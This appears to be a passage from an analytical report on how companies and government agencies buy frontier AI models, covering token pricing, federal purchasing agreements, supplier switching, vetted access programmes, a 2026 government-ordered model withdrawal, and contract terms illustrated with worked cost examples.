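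If this change lasts, it is a price reset, because sellers now charge for a different unit. But there is no sign that a jump in capability caused it. More likely, AI agents gradually came to use so many tokens that a flat fee no longer covered the cost of serving the heaviest users.

Many customers also commit to spending a minimum amount with a laboratory or cloud company in return for a discount. Most of these contracts are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how long they run, although the US government publishes more about its own contracts.

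### The OneGov agreements

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central purchasing agency. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates terms that any federal agency can use. The first AI deals were almost free. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude for $1, according to GSA (2025), and OpenAI offered ChatGPT at the same price for a year, according to MeriTalk. Google charged each agency $0.47 for Gemini.

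These were trial offers, and a month before they expired FedScoop found no public plan to replace them. OpenAI's new agreement started on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. According to GSA, agencies get 50% off token prices, with no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. Anthropic followed later that month with 40% off and no minimum purchase. Google has kept its $0.47 price by extending the old deal twice. The second extension, to 28 February 2027, appeared on GSA's website two days after the deal expired (Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

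The agreement fixes OpenAI's discount, not its prices, although GSA describes the pricing as stable. Assuming that the discount applies to the current list, agencies would pay twice as much if OpenAI doubled its list prices, and would pay less immediately if it cut them. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list price, but their discounts differ. If the agreements cover both models, an agency pays $4 per million input tokens for Astra and $4.80 for Fable 5.2.

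Contracts like these would need little rewriting after a jump. The agency has not promised to buy anything, so no spending commitment would stop it from moving its work to a better model the next day.

### How often firms change models

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey of large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for the investment firm a16z, which owns a stake in OpenAI. The survey covered senior executives at 100 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The sample was not random, and all of the companies were already using AI, so the survey probably overstates how advanced the average large company is in its use of AI.

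It found that 81% of the companies were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. OpenAI's models were in use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. Use of Anthropic's models had grown more than use of any other leading laboratory's since May 2025, but most companies seem to have added them without dropping OpenAI's. In a survey of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 81% similarly expected to rely on at least two suppliers in 2026. Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, so it has an interest in that answer.

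Neither survey measured how often a company moves a given job from one supplier to another. The investment firm Menlo Ventures asked in 2024 why organisations changed models, and Willison (2024) quotes the results. Respondents could give several reasons, and the most common was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). A jump would directly affect only performance and new capabilities, and a buyer could still reject the better model because of its price or its security terms.

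Companies upgrade much faster when they can stay with the same supplier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by the end of January 46% of its customers in the a16z survey had the model in production. Among Anthropic's customers, 75% were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, both released within about the previous four months. A company counts as a user even if it runs the model for only one job. Many OpenAI customers also kept older models because those still worked well enough.

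So a jump would probably reach the leader's existing customers within weeks, and everyone else later.

### What slows a change and what speeds it up

A new supplier usually has to pass a security review, agree legal terms and connect its model to the customer's software. This helps explain why 65% of the companies in the a16z survey preferred to buy from established software suppliers when they could. Their executives cited trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Wang and colleagues also found that the cost of switching was rising.

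Government buyers add their own conditions. GSA has proposed a standard contract clause for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. If the final clause excluded open-source models, agencies could not use the cheapest alternative to a leading laboratory's models, and the laboratory might be able to charge government a premium for longer than it could charge other buyers.

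Budgets are less of an obstacle while they are growing. The average company in the a16z survey was spending about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. It could spend some of the extra $4.6 million on a better model without cancelling a contract. If its budget were flat, it would have to take the money from something else.

Technical changes are making it easier to switch AI suppliers. Most models accept requests in similar formats, and VKTR notes that a company can send some of its work to another supplier without replacing the rest of its software. Large companies have also moved away from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) and rely more on written instructions, which are easier to transfer to a new model.

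Some organisations use routing software, which sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it adequately. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month, of which 900 are easy. A cheap model charges $0.60 a task and a strong one $2.40. Sending everything to the strong model costs $2,400, while routing costs 900 × $0.60 + 100 × $2.40 = $780. If a laboratory then releases a much better model at $12 a task, and 30 of the hard tasks need it, the firm can add it to the router the same day, and its monthly bill rises to $1,068.

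Routing therefore makes buyers respond to a jump sooner but also limits what the leader can earn. In this example the new model gets only 3% of the tasks, and the firm still pays the old prices for the rest. The main risk is that the router underestimates a task's difficulty and picks an inadequate model, which saves a dollar or two but may cause an expensive failure.

### When a model is not for sale

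All of this assumes that anyone with enough money can buy the new model. For two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, only organisations it had chosen could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the access programme, which began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

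Price played almost no part in this, because Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits and the high list price applied only after the preview. If 50 organisations had split the full amount equally, each would have had $2 million, enough for about 267,000 jobs the size of the insurer's report in the opening example.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In most cases, such an attack might affect more than 100 million people. A water company could therefore get access that a hedge fund could not buy at any price. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

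Being chosen was useful to the first partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. But the benefit was limited by the work of checking, disclosing and repairing those flaws, which Anthropic reported had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic has since replaced the invitation with an application. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since 6 October, and existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. Biologists have a separate programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only through these programmes and is priced the same as Fable 5.2, so customers must prove who they are to use the stronger version's hacking and biology skills, but they don't pay more.

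Some buyers find the new models' data retention terms harder to accept than a high price. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos customers for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, and it introduced the same period for Fable 5. A hospital or bank whose rules forbid suppliers from keeping its data may have to refuse the model or negotiate an exception. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme that already had an agreement against retention can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

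Customer vetting is the clearest lasting change in purchasing that followed from a jump. Eight months later it is still in place and has become more formal. But it mainly covers hacking and biology, and most customers have never needed to apply. As open-weight models with similar hacking skills spread, vetted access may also become less valuable to the customers who qualify.

### The June withdrawal

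A buyer can also lose a model it already has. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

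To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the reasons.

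The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had added a new filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

The interruption was short, but it mattered because leads in AI are also short. Forty-five days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic released Opus 5, which matched it at a lower price. Nobody could buy Fable 5 for about 18 of those days, or 40% of the time. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, so a firm that had tested its work on Opus 4.8 could carry on without finding a new supplier.

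Foreign buyers have more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. A European company that signs a three-year contract for an American model now has to allow for the chance that the US government will interrupt its access.

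### Access before release

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order telling officials to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

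The order calls this framework voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but has not published it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that nobody outside knew which models it covered.

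Early commentators on the order disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued on 4 June that the order had ruled out an approval agency for AI while also building the tests such an agency would need. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout welcomed the absence of a "federal permission slip" but worried that the review process could become gatekeeping that favours established companies. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) was more critical, arguing on 8 June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

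The case for calling it licensing rests mostly on what happened next. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Axios reported government clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. It argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a different part of the political spectrum, argued that these events confirmed its author's view when the order was signed that the voluntary programme was really compulsory pre-approval.

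The public evidence shows one compulsory withdrawal after release and one delay that a company accepted. That falls short of a true licence, which would require every developer to get permission in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models to the public in September. But the critics are right about the practical effect, because in the summer of 2026 the government's view influenced when customers could buy the best models, and buyers had no published rule for predicting that view.

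Federal purchasing could make the framework binding without a licence. Tillipman explains that an agency can make participation a condition of bidding or give participants a better score. She points to FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and later became law. Contractors may pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so a laboratory could face it without signing a federal contract. Tillipman wrote before the framework existed, and this remains a prediction.

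The government can also act against a supplier for reasons unrelated to capability. After a contract dispute earlier in 2026, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. A court then temporarily blocked both measures. The Pentagon has spread its own risk across suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for work on classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

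### A three-year commitment and a jump in month six

An invented insurer has 1,000 claims files to process each month. An employee would cost $200 a file. The insurer signs a three-year contract with supplier A and commits to spending $20,000 a month. A's model costs $20 a file and succeeds half of the time, and checking costs $10 a file. Each month the insurer therefore spends

$20,000 (model) + $10,000 (checking) + $100,000 (failed files) = $130,000.

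At the end of month six, supplier B releases a model that succeeds 80% of the time and costs $40 a file. The insurer expects supplier A to match it eventually, at no extra charge, but doesn't know when. The insurer has three choices.

It can wait, and go on spending $130,000 a month until A catches up.

The insurer can switch to B. The security review and integration take two months and cost $50,000. After that, it pays B $40,000 a month, still owes A its $20,000, and spends $10,000 on checking and $40,000 on failed files. The monthly total is $110,000, so the insurer saves $20,000 a month until A catches up.

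The insurer can instead renegotiate with A. Suppose A agrees, after a month of talks, to halve its charge until its model is as good as B's. The insurer then saves $10,000 a month and has nothing to install.

The table shows the total saving compared with waiting. The last two rows assume the insurer had prepared to switch. In one, it has already approved B as a second supplier, so the switch takes half a month and costs $10,000. In the other, it made its commitment to a cloud company that sells both models, so money spent on B counts towards the minimum.

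| Choice | A catches up after 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to B | −$50,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Renegotiate with A | $10,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Switch, with B already approved | $20,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| Switch, with a commitment that covers both | −$50,000 | $110,000 | $350,000 |

Without preparation, the insurer gains from switching only if A takes more than four and a half months to catch up. Four of the six leads listed earlier were shorter than that. Switching is better than renegotiating only if A takes more than eight months, and only GPT-4's lead lasted that long. The comparison slightly overstates the case for waiting, because those leads ended when any rival caught up, and the insurer needs A itself to catch up.

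A has no obligation to renegotiate, however good that option looks in the table. The insurer has already promised to pay, and its main threat is to leave in two and a half years. A might ask for an extra year in return, which would commit the insurer to another $240,000 to save $50,000.

A fixed price could cost this insurer more than a jump would if market prices fall steadily. Suppose the contract sets the price at $20 a file, while the market price of the same work falls threefold a year, the slow end of the range suggested earlier. Over the remaining 30 months, the insurer would pay A $600,000 for work that would cost about $204,000 at market prices. The difference of $396,000 is larger than any figure in the table.

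### Changing the contract

The length of a contract matters less than what it obliges the customer to buy. OpenAI's 27-month agreement with GSA carries little risk for agencies because they can stop using it at any time. Shorter terms also protect customers from being locked into a price while the market falls. If prices fall threefold a year, three one-year contracts at the market price cost an average of (1 + 1/3 + 1/9) ÷ 3 = 48% of the first year's price. A three-year fixed price would need a 52% discount to match that.

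A price reopener lets the customer renegotiate if a specified event happens, such as a rival offering a better model for the same money. The event is hard to define. Scores on a capability index are uncertain by about three points either way, so the two sides could argue for months over whether a rival was ahead. A published list price is easier to check. GSA's percentage discounts work like an automatic reopener, but they follow the supplier's own list prices, so the customer's price wouldn't fall if the supplier fell behind its rivals without cutting its list prices.

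Guaranteed capacity is more useful to a customer of the leader. After a jump, the leader may not have enough chips for everyone, and a customer with reserved capacity can keep working while others wait. The guarantee should cover future models, because otherwise it may apply only to an older one. Guaranteed capacity would not have helped in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw a model even though it had the capacity to supply it. A customer could instead ask for a refund and a tested substitute whenever a model becomes unavailable.

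Having a second supplier makes switching faster, but it costs money even before a jump happens. If the insurer spent $2,000 a month on keeping B approved and its software compatible, it would pay $72,000 over three years. The preparation would gain it $50,000 over its best option without it if A took six months to catch up, and $70,000 if A took 12, so a single jump of this size would not cover the cost. Most large companies have several suppliers anyway, because different models are better at different work, and they get this protection almost as a by-product.

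Payment by result would be the biggest change, since it replaces the token as the unit of sale. Some companies already sell customer-service software this way, charging for each enquiry resolved. Suppose the insurer pays $40 for each file the model completes and nothing for failures. At 50% success, it pays an average of $20 a file, as before. If the model improves to 80%, the insurer pays an average of $32 but saves $60 in employees' time, so both sides gain. The seller also has to decide how much reasoning to use on each file, which protects the insurer from the large bills that maximum effort settings can produce.

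The seller takes on more risk in return, so it may refuse difficult files or ask for a higher price for them. The two sides also need a test of success that neither can manipulate. Such a test is fairly easy to set for a resolved enquiry or a program that has to pass agreed checks, but much harder for legal advice. The price per result can also go out of date. If rivals were soon completing the same files for $10 each, the insurer would be overpaying at $40, just as it would under a fixed price per token.
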